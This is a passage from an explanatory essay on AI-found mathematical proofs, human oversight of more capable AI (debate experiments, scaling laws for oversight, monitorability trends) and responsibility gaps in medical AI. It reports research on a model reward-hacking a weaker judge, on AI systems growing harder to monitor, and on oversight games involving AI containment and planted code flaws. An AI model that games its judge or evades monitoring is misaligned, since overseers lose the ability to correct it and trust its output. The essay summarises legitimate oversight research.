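The code soon became much shorter. Volunteers first tried to remove unused parts automatically, but Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that they could cut only about 8% and that their version never compiled. They found that the final argument took up just 6.6% of the code. The rest consisted of tools the argument needed, including many established theories that Lean's library lacked.

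On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines, and another, meant for human readers, has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the shorter edition and found that all six kernels accepted it. At a minute per line, a person could read it in about 160 working days. They might not understand it, but it is no longer too long to check by hand.

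Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the proof for the original Riemann hypothesis, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November is still incomplete. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen assumptions but does not fully prove any of them.

A readable explanation needs checking separately, because it may not match the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which model fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so verifying the Lean proof did not establish that the written proof was right.

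People have already understood some other AI proofs. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. People can now see why the assumption was false, although the practical saving is tiny, about 1% for a million numbers if nothing else changes.

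A month later, a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on certain problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, some AI-assisted proofs were much easier to follow than others. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three of them by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was already readable. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations had a clear strategy but needed better writing. The Riemann proof was the least digested, and seemed to use the full power of the Langlands programme, a vast effort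 to connect number theory with other parts of mathematics.

These examples make it unlikely that AI proofs are beyond human understanding in general. People found the Riemann proof hard to follow partly because it was long, badly organised and only a few days old. AI may also help them understand it, as it has already helped shorten it. Once a mathematician can follow the argument unaided, they no longer have to rely on the AI that explained it.

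### Could a person have proved it?

People might have been able to prove the hypothesis themselves, even though nobody had in 167 years. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of Alessandro Masullo's attempt to prove the generalised hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the draft as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been studying it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good".

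About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft that they had found with the help of AI models. Number 10 reports that Conrad said the draft was "undergoing major revision". Williams wrote that mathematicians were still working through it on 24 November. At the start of December, the proof remained unconfirmed.

If Masullo's proof is correct, a person could prove the hypothesis unaided, and AI's proof was only the first to be confirmed. Even if it is wrong, someone else might still have succeeded later. AI systems have also failed at this problem. When Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis in an earlier attempt, Claude found only a weaker result.

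In November 2026, mathematicians depended on AI for the only confirmed proof. They do not need Claude to keep using the theorem, because the proof serves as a certificate that they have copies of and can check themselves. If they lost Claude, they would lose only Claude's help with the next problem. A hospital that lost its ECG network would be unable to screen its next patient in the same way.

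## Can people oversee AI that is better at the task than they are?

A certificate lets people check an answer they could not have found, but most work that people give to AI comes without one. An overseer may then have only their own judgment to check the AI's answer against. If the AI is better at the task, the overseer will usually be wrong when the two disagree.

Suppose a machine decides yes-or-no cases and is right 95% of the time, while its overseer would be right 70% of the time. Suppose too that their mistakes are independent, so the cases that fool the machine are no harder than usual for the overseer. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

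$$(0.95 \times 0.30) + (0.05 \times 0.70) = 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.32$$

Out of 1,000 cases, the overseer and the machine would disagree on about 320. The machine would be right in 285 of those and the overseer in 35, or about 11%. An overseer who overrode the machine at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 95% to 70%, because every final answer would be the overseer's own.

### When an override helps

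The machine is right in 95% of cases, so before anyone looks at a case, the odds are 19 to 1 in its favour. An override is justified only if the overseer has evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The overseer's own disagreement is much weaker evidence, because they disagree with 70% of the machine's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. That makes a disagreement only about 2.3 times as likely when the machine is wrong, so after one, the odds are still about 8 to 1 in the machine's favour.

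Information that the machine did not have can be strong enough to justify overriding it. An independent test that contradicts 98% of the machine's wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones is 49 times as likely to contradict a wrong answer as a right one, so its disagreement would justify an override. A simple fact might also be enough, such as learning that someone uploaded the wrong patient's file.

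Knowing where the machine is weak also helps. Suppose the machine is right only half the time in 5% of cases, and the overseer can recognise those cases. If the overseer is still right 70% of the time in them, and overrides the machine only there, overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, which removes a fifth of the mistakes.

An overseer may also notice that conditions have changed. If the machine's accuracy drops to 60% at a new clinic while the overseer's stays the same, the overseer is now the better judge and would disagree with the machine in 46% of cases instead of 32%. The overseer can see this warning without knowing any of the right answers.

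A person who can only guess gets no such warning, because they would disagree with the machine half the time however accurate it was. If the machine were right 95% of the time, they would be right in only 5% of those disagreements. A cardiologist looking for a weak heart in a normal-looking ECG is in this position, and needs a reason to override the machine that does not depend on their own reading of the ECG.

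When an overseer with some skill disagrees with the machine, investigating is better than overriding it. If the overseer who is right 70% of the time sent all 320 disputed cases for a perfect test, they would catch 35 of the machine's 50 mistakes without changing any of its right answers.

### How people and AI do together

Experiments on people working with AI are mostly consistent with this arithmetic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

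Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which researchers usually count as a small effect. When people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

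Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either alone.

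If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds. On that assumption, people came close to the best possible result on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, people are worst at judging when to overrule the AI on the tasks where they most need it.

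Across these experiments, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answer or stated how confident it was. How the work is divided may matter more. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

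The analysis left out tasks that people cannot do alone, because it required a score for people working without AI. It also covered only AI systems from 2023 and earlier. It is therefore indirect evidence about capability dependence, though people are unlikely to be better at correcting AI on tasks where they have no skill at all.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Accepting an answer becomes a mistake when the overseer has good evidence that it is wrong, or could easily get such evidence. In the example at the start, an overseer who has only their own opinion to go on should accept every answer.

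*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have looked up the cases. Language models make this kind of lapse easier because they state inventions as fluently and confidently as facts. People also tend to accept an answer when checking it would take more time and attention than they have, which is always true of tasks they cannot do themselves.

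Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents. The number involving too much reliance on AI has risen since 2015, but the total has risen too, so the increase may just reflect wider use.

Oversight gets harder when the AI is an agent, meaning a system that carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files or sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects reports of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because an agent keeps asking for permission. If an agent made 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 was harmful, someone who gave each request 30 seconds would spend 100 minutes a day on them and see about one harmful request per working week. Most people would start approving requests without checking them well before the end of the first week.

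Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they have to step in. Even an overseer who never had the skill can lose track of what the system is doing. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's studies, many of them about programmers. They do not test their proposals, which include moving staff between duties and adding pauses before important decisions.

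Another common suggestion is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The method is of little use to people who can't come up with an answer of their own.

Workers may also have rational reasons to check less, as in the model described earlier. Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can therefore lead some workers to produce worse results. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time and a worker catches half of its mistakes and corrects three-quarters of those, the result is right 87.5% of the time. If the AI improves to 85% and the worker stops checking, the result is right only 85% of the time.

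### Debate between two AIs

If people cannot judge an AI's work by themselves, perhaps another AI can help them. The best-known proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Debate resembles the interactive proofs described earlier, but it relies on the judge's good sense instead of mathematics.

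The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If one debater falsely says that a 500-page contract has no cancellation clause, the other can quote the clause, and the judge can check it by reading one paragraph.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran an early test of debate that worked well. They gave AI debaters a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. The judges could not see the story. The debaters argued for three rounds, each using up to 150 words per round, and software confirmed quotations that matched the story exactly. For comparison, some other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and others answered without any help.

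| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one most likely to win. This made the AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because in that setting persuasion helped the wrong answer more than the right one.

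*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. That should worry anyone who relies on one chatbot, but the comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because a chatbot that is usually right is a better adviser than one that has to defend a falsehood half the time.

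The experiment's conditions also favored debate. The judges' only disadvantage was that they had not read the story, and Khan and colleagues had chosen questions that every reader with enough time answered correctly. Confirmed quotations gave the judges some evidence they could trust, but much of what AI does for people offers nothing similar to quote. Later experiments in which the judge could see all the material found smaller benefits or none.

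### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games, each between a guard and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

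$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

The guard wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and one time in 11 against an opponent rated 400 points higher. A model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues worked out how each game rating changes as models become more capable overall.

They then calculated what would happen with a system 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, allowing for a chain of overseers in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to work. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time.

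Even with the best number of steps, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% in finding a flaw that another model had planted in a program, and 9.4% in a role-play about containing an AI. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

These figures come from simple games, and the one for debate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, so the figures are not forecasts. Still, US regulators want the yearly chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000, and a method that fails about half the time is far from meeting that standard.

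### Newer results on debate

Experiments from 2026 show more clearly when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it on programming and logic problems. One AI proposed a solution, a second AI, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI, the judge, decided whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem. In three of five combinations of models, the judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

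Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two cases where it failed, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and took its opinion as evidence. This looks a lot like automation bias in a machine. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. They also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds added nothing, which would make the method cheaper to run.

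Debate may be more valuable while developers are training an AI. Developers often reward a model for answers that a judge accepts. If the judge is weaker than the model, the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, it became steadily worse at recognising correct answers, and the model's accuracy rose and then fell even as its rewards kept rising.

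When Kenton and colleagues added a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they trained it with the correct answers. The critic raised the peak by only about two percentage points, but it also kept accuracy near that peak. This matters because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

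Critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping critiques at 150 words, but they admit that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle flaw.

All the judges in those two studies were AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments. They used little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

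Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the right statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Judges who questioned a single adviser did not improve. This is good evidence that a debate can correct a false belief. But with only about a hundred people in each experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The best result for people, 65.3%, came from combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been chance.

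AI judges had mixed results. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A company that replaces human judges with a cheaper model therefore can't assume a method that helps people will also help the model.

Researchers can also help a weaker judge by having an AI split a hard question into easier ones, training a model to grade each step of an answer, or building layers of AI judges with people at the top. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), grading each step has worked best in mathematics, where people can often tell whether a step is right, and it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents in real use.

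### Why researchers test questions they can already answer

Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers need an answer key to score the judge. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason, although they intend the method for work such as open-ended research, which has no answer key. If it had one, developers could train the AI with it and would not need debate.

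Testing debate on questions whose answers the researchers already know is a sensible way to begin, but it leaves a lot unproved. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues could always have one debater argue for the right answer only because they knew what it was. In real research, both debaters may be wrong, and two copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

The judges in these tests could also usually check something themselves. People may be able to do the same on some tasks beyond human ability, because a critic can direct them to one item out of ten million, or to the faulty step in a long argument.

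Oversight is hardest when the task depends on perception. Two AIs could argue about whether a normal-looking ECG comes from someone with a weak heart, but if the evidence is a pattern that no cardiologist can see, the judge has nothing to check and can only decide which AI sounds more convincing. Researchers could test this by using ultrasound scans, which the judges would not see, to establish the correct answers. This would test capability dependence far better than asking judges about a story they have not read. Elasky and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their result extends beyond problems that a computer can check.

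### Monitoring in late 2026

People who cannot judge an AI's answers can still watch how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies commonly have a second AI review an AI agent's actions and written reasoning. The second AI can then stop harmful actions or alert a person.

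Overseeing such AI is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the new models AISI tested. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring methods as new, with limits that researchers do not yet understand well.

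Records of what an agent did are also only a start. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37, but only four clearly showed that whoever checked the agent's work was independent of the agent. (Companies may have controls that they do not describe in public.)

The main reason to think that today's most capable models are safe seems to be their limited abilities rather than good oversight. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they might pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the claim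 was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report.

An argument that relies on models' limited ability is unlikely to hold for long. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that models were quickly getting better at the skills involved in AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. Developers may therefore struggle to tell when their models have become too capable for this argument to apply.

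The argument matters most for general-purpose agents that can act on their own. The ECG network is better than any cardiologist at its one task, but it can only produce a score, so a hospital needs to worry only about its mistakes.

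## Who is answerable when the work goes wrong?

Suppose a hospital used to give every older patient with diabetes a heart ultrasound. The waiting list grew too long, so the hospital bought a neural network like the Mayo Clinic's, which detects weak hearts from electrocardiograms (ECGs) that look normal to doctors. The hospital now scans only the patients the network flags.

The network clears a 64-year-old woman who feels well, based on her ECG. A cardiologist looks at the same ECG and finds nothing wrong, because it shows no sign of disease that a cardiologist could detect. Two months later she dies suddenly, and a post-mortem shows that her heart had been weak for some time. A scan would have revealed this, and treatment might have saved her.

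Her family could blame the doctor who sent her home, the hospital, the company that made the network, or the regulator that approved it, and each of them could offer an excuse.

To judge those excuses, suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a year, 20 of them with a heart this weak, as in the earlier example. Using the network leads to about 157 scans and misses three of the 20, including this woman. Scanning everyone would take 1,000 scans but would find all 20.

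### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains how people apply these conditions to ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, so anyone who uses it as directed takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, its maker is.

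Sometimes no one is to blame. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, people treat the loss as an accident and share the cost.

Matthias argues that machines that learn will often make mistakes for which no one can fairly be blamed. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct a mistake, but the maker of a neural network cannot read what it has learned and has to infer this from tests. If the network goes on learning after it is sold, its behaviour also depends on experiences that the maker never saw. The maker then lacks the control and knowledge that blame requires, and so does the user. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, and thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines to avoid it, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

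In one of his examples, which resembles the hospital's case, a program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. An expert could take responsibility for each diagnosis by checking it, but Matthias points out that a place with such an expert would not need the program. Those areas could at least send the images to a pathologist elsewhere, whereas the hospital has no such option because no cardiologist can check the network's reading of an ECG by eye.

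The argument has a weak point, though, because people can be responsible for risks as well as for particular events. Matthias rejects the reply that the maker can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, noting correctly that a statistic does not guarantee that the machine will never make a mistake. But a company that knowingly sells cars whose brakes fail one time in a thousand cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not know which cars would crash. The hospital likewise could know that the network would miss about three patients like this woman every year, even though it could not know that she would be one of them.

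### The doctor

The doctor has the best excuse. Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. No doctor could have found the weak heart by reading the ECG, so the doctor had no duty to find it that way.

The doctor could have ordered a scan anyway, but had no reason to choose this patient over the others the network had cleared. A cleared patient has about a 1 in 280 chance of having a heart this weak. A doctor who ordered scans for everyone at that risk would order 843 a year to find three weak hearts, and the waiting list would be as long as before.

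This excuse covers only what the doctor could not do. If the woman had complained of breathlessness, the doctor would have had good reason to order a scan whatever the network's result, and might be at fault for ignoring her complaint. The doctor could also have told her that an all-clear leaves a small risk, and that she should come back if she developed symptoms.

People may still blame the doctor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, even when they had little control over the automated system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In these accidents, a person took the blame and protected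 the technology's reputation. Elish studied a few well-known accidents in depth, so her work shows that this happens but not how often.

More recently, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that blaming only the driver is too simple. Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and the state had allowed it in order to attract technology companies. Still, the driver could have seen the pedestrian by watching the road, whereas the doctor was watching and could not have seen anything, so putting all the blame on the doctor would be even less fair.

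### The hospital

The hospital could not have detected the network's mistake either, but it did not have to rely on the network. It could have gone on scanning everyone, or scanned some of the patients the network cleared. "Ought implies can" therefore does not excuse the hospital's decision to rely on the network as it did.

Philosophers use the idea of tracing to explain why an earlier decision matters. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot control how the coin lands, but is answerable for leaving the matter to chance.

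Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply similar reasoning to AI. If a military commander knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon and it unlawfully kills civilians, the commander can be to blame for deploying it, even though nobody can explain why the weapon hit those targets.

A decision to accept a risk can be a good one, so the hospital is not to blame merely because someone died. Blame depends largely on what it did with the 843 scans it saved. Suppose it gave them to patients who were already short of breath, and one in ten of those had a heart this weak. Doctors would then find about 84 weak hearts sooner, while missing three. That would be a reasonable choice, which the hospital could defend to the woman's family. If the hospital simply cut the scans to save money, its decision would be much harder to defend.

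The hospital also had an unusually good opportunity to test the network while it was still scanning everyone. It could have run the network on the same patients for a year and counted how many weak hearts the network missed, without doing any extra scans. If the network had found only 12 of the 20 instead of 17, the hospital would have learned that the network worked less well on these patients than the maker's tests suggested. A hospital that skipped this test cannot say it had no way of knowing how well the network worked on its own patients.

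There is an important difference between this hospital and one that had never screened these patients. If the alternative to the network is no screening at all, all 20 weak hearts go undetected, and a patient the network misses is usually no worse off than she would have been without it. The woman was worse off because the hospital had replaced a scan that would have found her condition. In capability dependence, whether a missed case is a harm therefore depends partly on what the AI displaced. (An all-clear could also do harm by itself, if it led a patient to ignore later symptoms.)

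### The maker and the regulator

The maker cannot say why the network cleared this woman, but many of the maker's decisions affected her. It chose the patients used to train and test the network and, unless it left this to the hospital, the score at which the network flags a patient. If her score was just below that threshold, a lower one would have sent her for a scan, although it would also have sent more healthy people.

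Matthias thinks that the makers of the lung-cancer program would be blameless for its false alarms if they had done all they could to avoid missing a cancer and had made the program's limits clear. He adds, of another example, that a maker might be responsible for selling a machine without warning of its dangers. Blame therefore depends largely on what the maker told the hospital. If the maker reported that the network misses about one weak heart in seven, the hospital knew of that risk when it bought the network. If the maker left out evidence that the network did worse in people with diabetes, the maker is to blame, and the hospital has a better excuse.

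The regulator decided what evidence the maker had to provide, though it did not choose how the hospital used the network. Suppose it approved the network to help doctors find more patients to scan, but the hospital used it to scan fewer. The regulator could reasonably reply that it had never approved that use. Its reply would be weaker if it had done nothing despite knowing that many hospitals were doing the same.

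Experts should not be the only people who decide how many missed patients are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that an engineer may sincerely believe nobody was at fault because everyone followed normal practice, while a well-informed outsider thinks that practice was too careless. Courts have faced this problem in medicine and have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about what is negligent.

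### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that AI can leave a gap in each:

- **Culpability** is deserving blame for a wrong. There is a gap if the woman's death was avoidable but each person involved has a good excuse. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. The doctor can tell the family why the hospital uses the network, but cannot tell them why it cleared her.
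- **Public accountability** is the duty of officials to explain their actions to citizens, who can question and judge them. If this is a public hospital, and the maker keeps its test results secret, managers may be unable to defend their own policy.
- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm before it happens. There is a gap if the engineers assume that the hospital will check the network on its own patients, while the hospital assumes that the engineers have already done so.

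Some of these gaps have causes other than AI. Large organisations have long had "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that none is clearly to blame. Neural networks make this worse because nobody can fully reconstruct how a network reached a result.

One kind of gap may have little to do with the others. The hospital might have a full defense of its decision, so that nobody deserves blame, and still have failed to explain it to anyone. Compensating the family would not give them that explanation.

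Better records alone would not close these gaps either. Shi and DiFranzo stress that accountability requires someone who can question those responsible, judge their answers and make them put things right. Of the 63 documents on AI agents in their study, only one clearly described how a person could challenge an agent's actions, and only two clearly described how to repair the damage. The woman's family would need both the hospital's records and someone with the power to act on what they show.

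### Is there really a gap?

Philosophers disagree about whether AI creates responsibility gaps and, if so, whether they matter. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that no such gap exists. In his view, moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technology, and blame is only one way of holding someone responsible.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes being answerable for a decision from being accountable for it. The answerable person is the one who should explain and justify the decision, while an accountable person, in the sense used in this debate, is an appropriate target for blame or praise. The hospital's director may be answerable for the woman's death without deserving blame for it. Tigard is probably right that somebody is nearly always answerable in this sense,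 but the family may also want to know whether anyone did wrong.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. The first demand is fair. In the hospital's case, most of the apparent gap disappears once people examine the decision to rely on the network as well as the mistake itself. If the hospital tested the network properly, used the saved scans well and warned its patients, there may be nobody to blame. That would be a tragedy, but people already accept that careful surgeons sometimes lose patients.

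The effects that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear partly meet the second demand. People who expect to escape blame may take less care, victims may go without compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat. The law can reduce the first two problems by making companies pay for harm even when they are not at fault. It is less clear that the law can do much about scapegoating.

John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he points out that people often have to choose between options that are all bad in some way, and may suffer for it afterwards. If a machine makes the choice, no one has to carry that burden. For example, if a hospital can offer scans to only 157 of the 1,000 patients who might need one, a doctor who had to pick the 157 might remember for years the patients they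 turned away.

This benefits the doctor, but part of the burden moves to whoever decided that there would be 157 scans instead of 300, and that person can still answer to the families. Danaher's argument is strongest where the hospital cannot get more scanners. If it could buy more, letting the network choose may only help managers forget that they are rationing care.

Nyholm and Lang, writing with Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby in 2023, accept that medical AI whose workings nobody can follow creates responsibility gaps. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harm, even when they are not strictly to blame for it. The hospital might promise in advance to investigate every such death, meet the family and compensate them. But such a promise is worth most when it is expensive to keep, and a hospital can decline to make it.

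### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent such gaps by setting conditions that a system should meet before anyone uses it. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons and was really their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may fail to help an injured stranger in the street, even though they know they should, because their fear does not respond to reasons. When someone acts because of brainwashing, the process that led to the action is not their own.

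Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two conditions for "meaningful human control", called tracking and tracing. Ratti's account of how scientists control machine learning, described earlier, adapts these conditions. The "system" that must meet them includes the people and rules around the machine, so here it means the whole screening programme.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter and to the facts those reasons depend on. Here the main reason is to find people whose hearts need treatment, so the programme should lead to a scan when a patient's heart is weak and behave differently if the heart is healthy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves had been photographed in it. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An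 ECG network might similarly have learned to recognise the type of machine that a heart clinic uses, and would then miss patients whose ECGs came from somewhere else.

No programme responds perfectly, so people have to decide how reliable it needs to be. One that finds 17 of 20 weak hearts responds to the right reason fairly well, and would do better if the hospital also scanned anyone with symptoms. But Kozlovski points out that reasons do not always favour one option. A hospital has good reason to avoid missing a weak heart and good reason to avoid hundreds of needless scans, and reasonable people can weigh these differently. Two hospitals could therefore set different thresholds without either being wrong.

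Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can and cannot do and recognises that they are responsible for what it does. Kozlovski stresses that an organisation cannot meet this condition just by naming somebody, because the person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on their responsibility.

The meaning of "understands" determines whether anyone can meet this condition in capability dependence. Kozlovski notes that the theory deliberately leaves this open. If the person has to understand how the network reaches its results, nobody qualifies, and no hospital could use it responsibly. If they have to know how the network usually behaves, how often it fails, and in which patients, a senior cardiologist could qualify after studying the test results. The second reading is more sensible because the cardiologist needs that knowledge to decide when to rely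 on the network.

In our case, the doctor who saw the woman was probably the wrong person to hold answerable, because they could not have changed the threshold or ordered a trial. The programme would meet the tracing condition if the hospital had put a cardiologist in charge who knew the network's error rate, checked it regularly and had the power to suspend the network. Her family would then know whom to ask, and that person could answer most of their questions.

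Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can have full meaningful control of a system and still use it for bad ends. A hospital that knowingly let patients die to save money might meet both of their conditions, tracing and tracking. There is also no agreement in medicine on exactly what meaningful human control requires. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the research, found a wide range of conditions, with tracing and tracking among those that came up often.

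### What EU law asks of overseers

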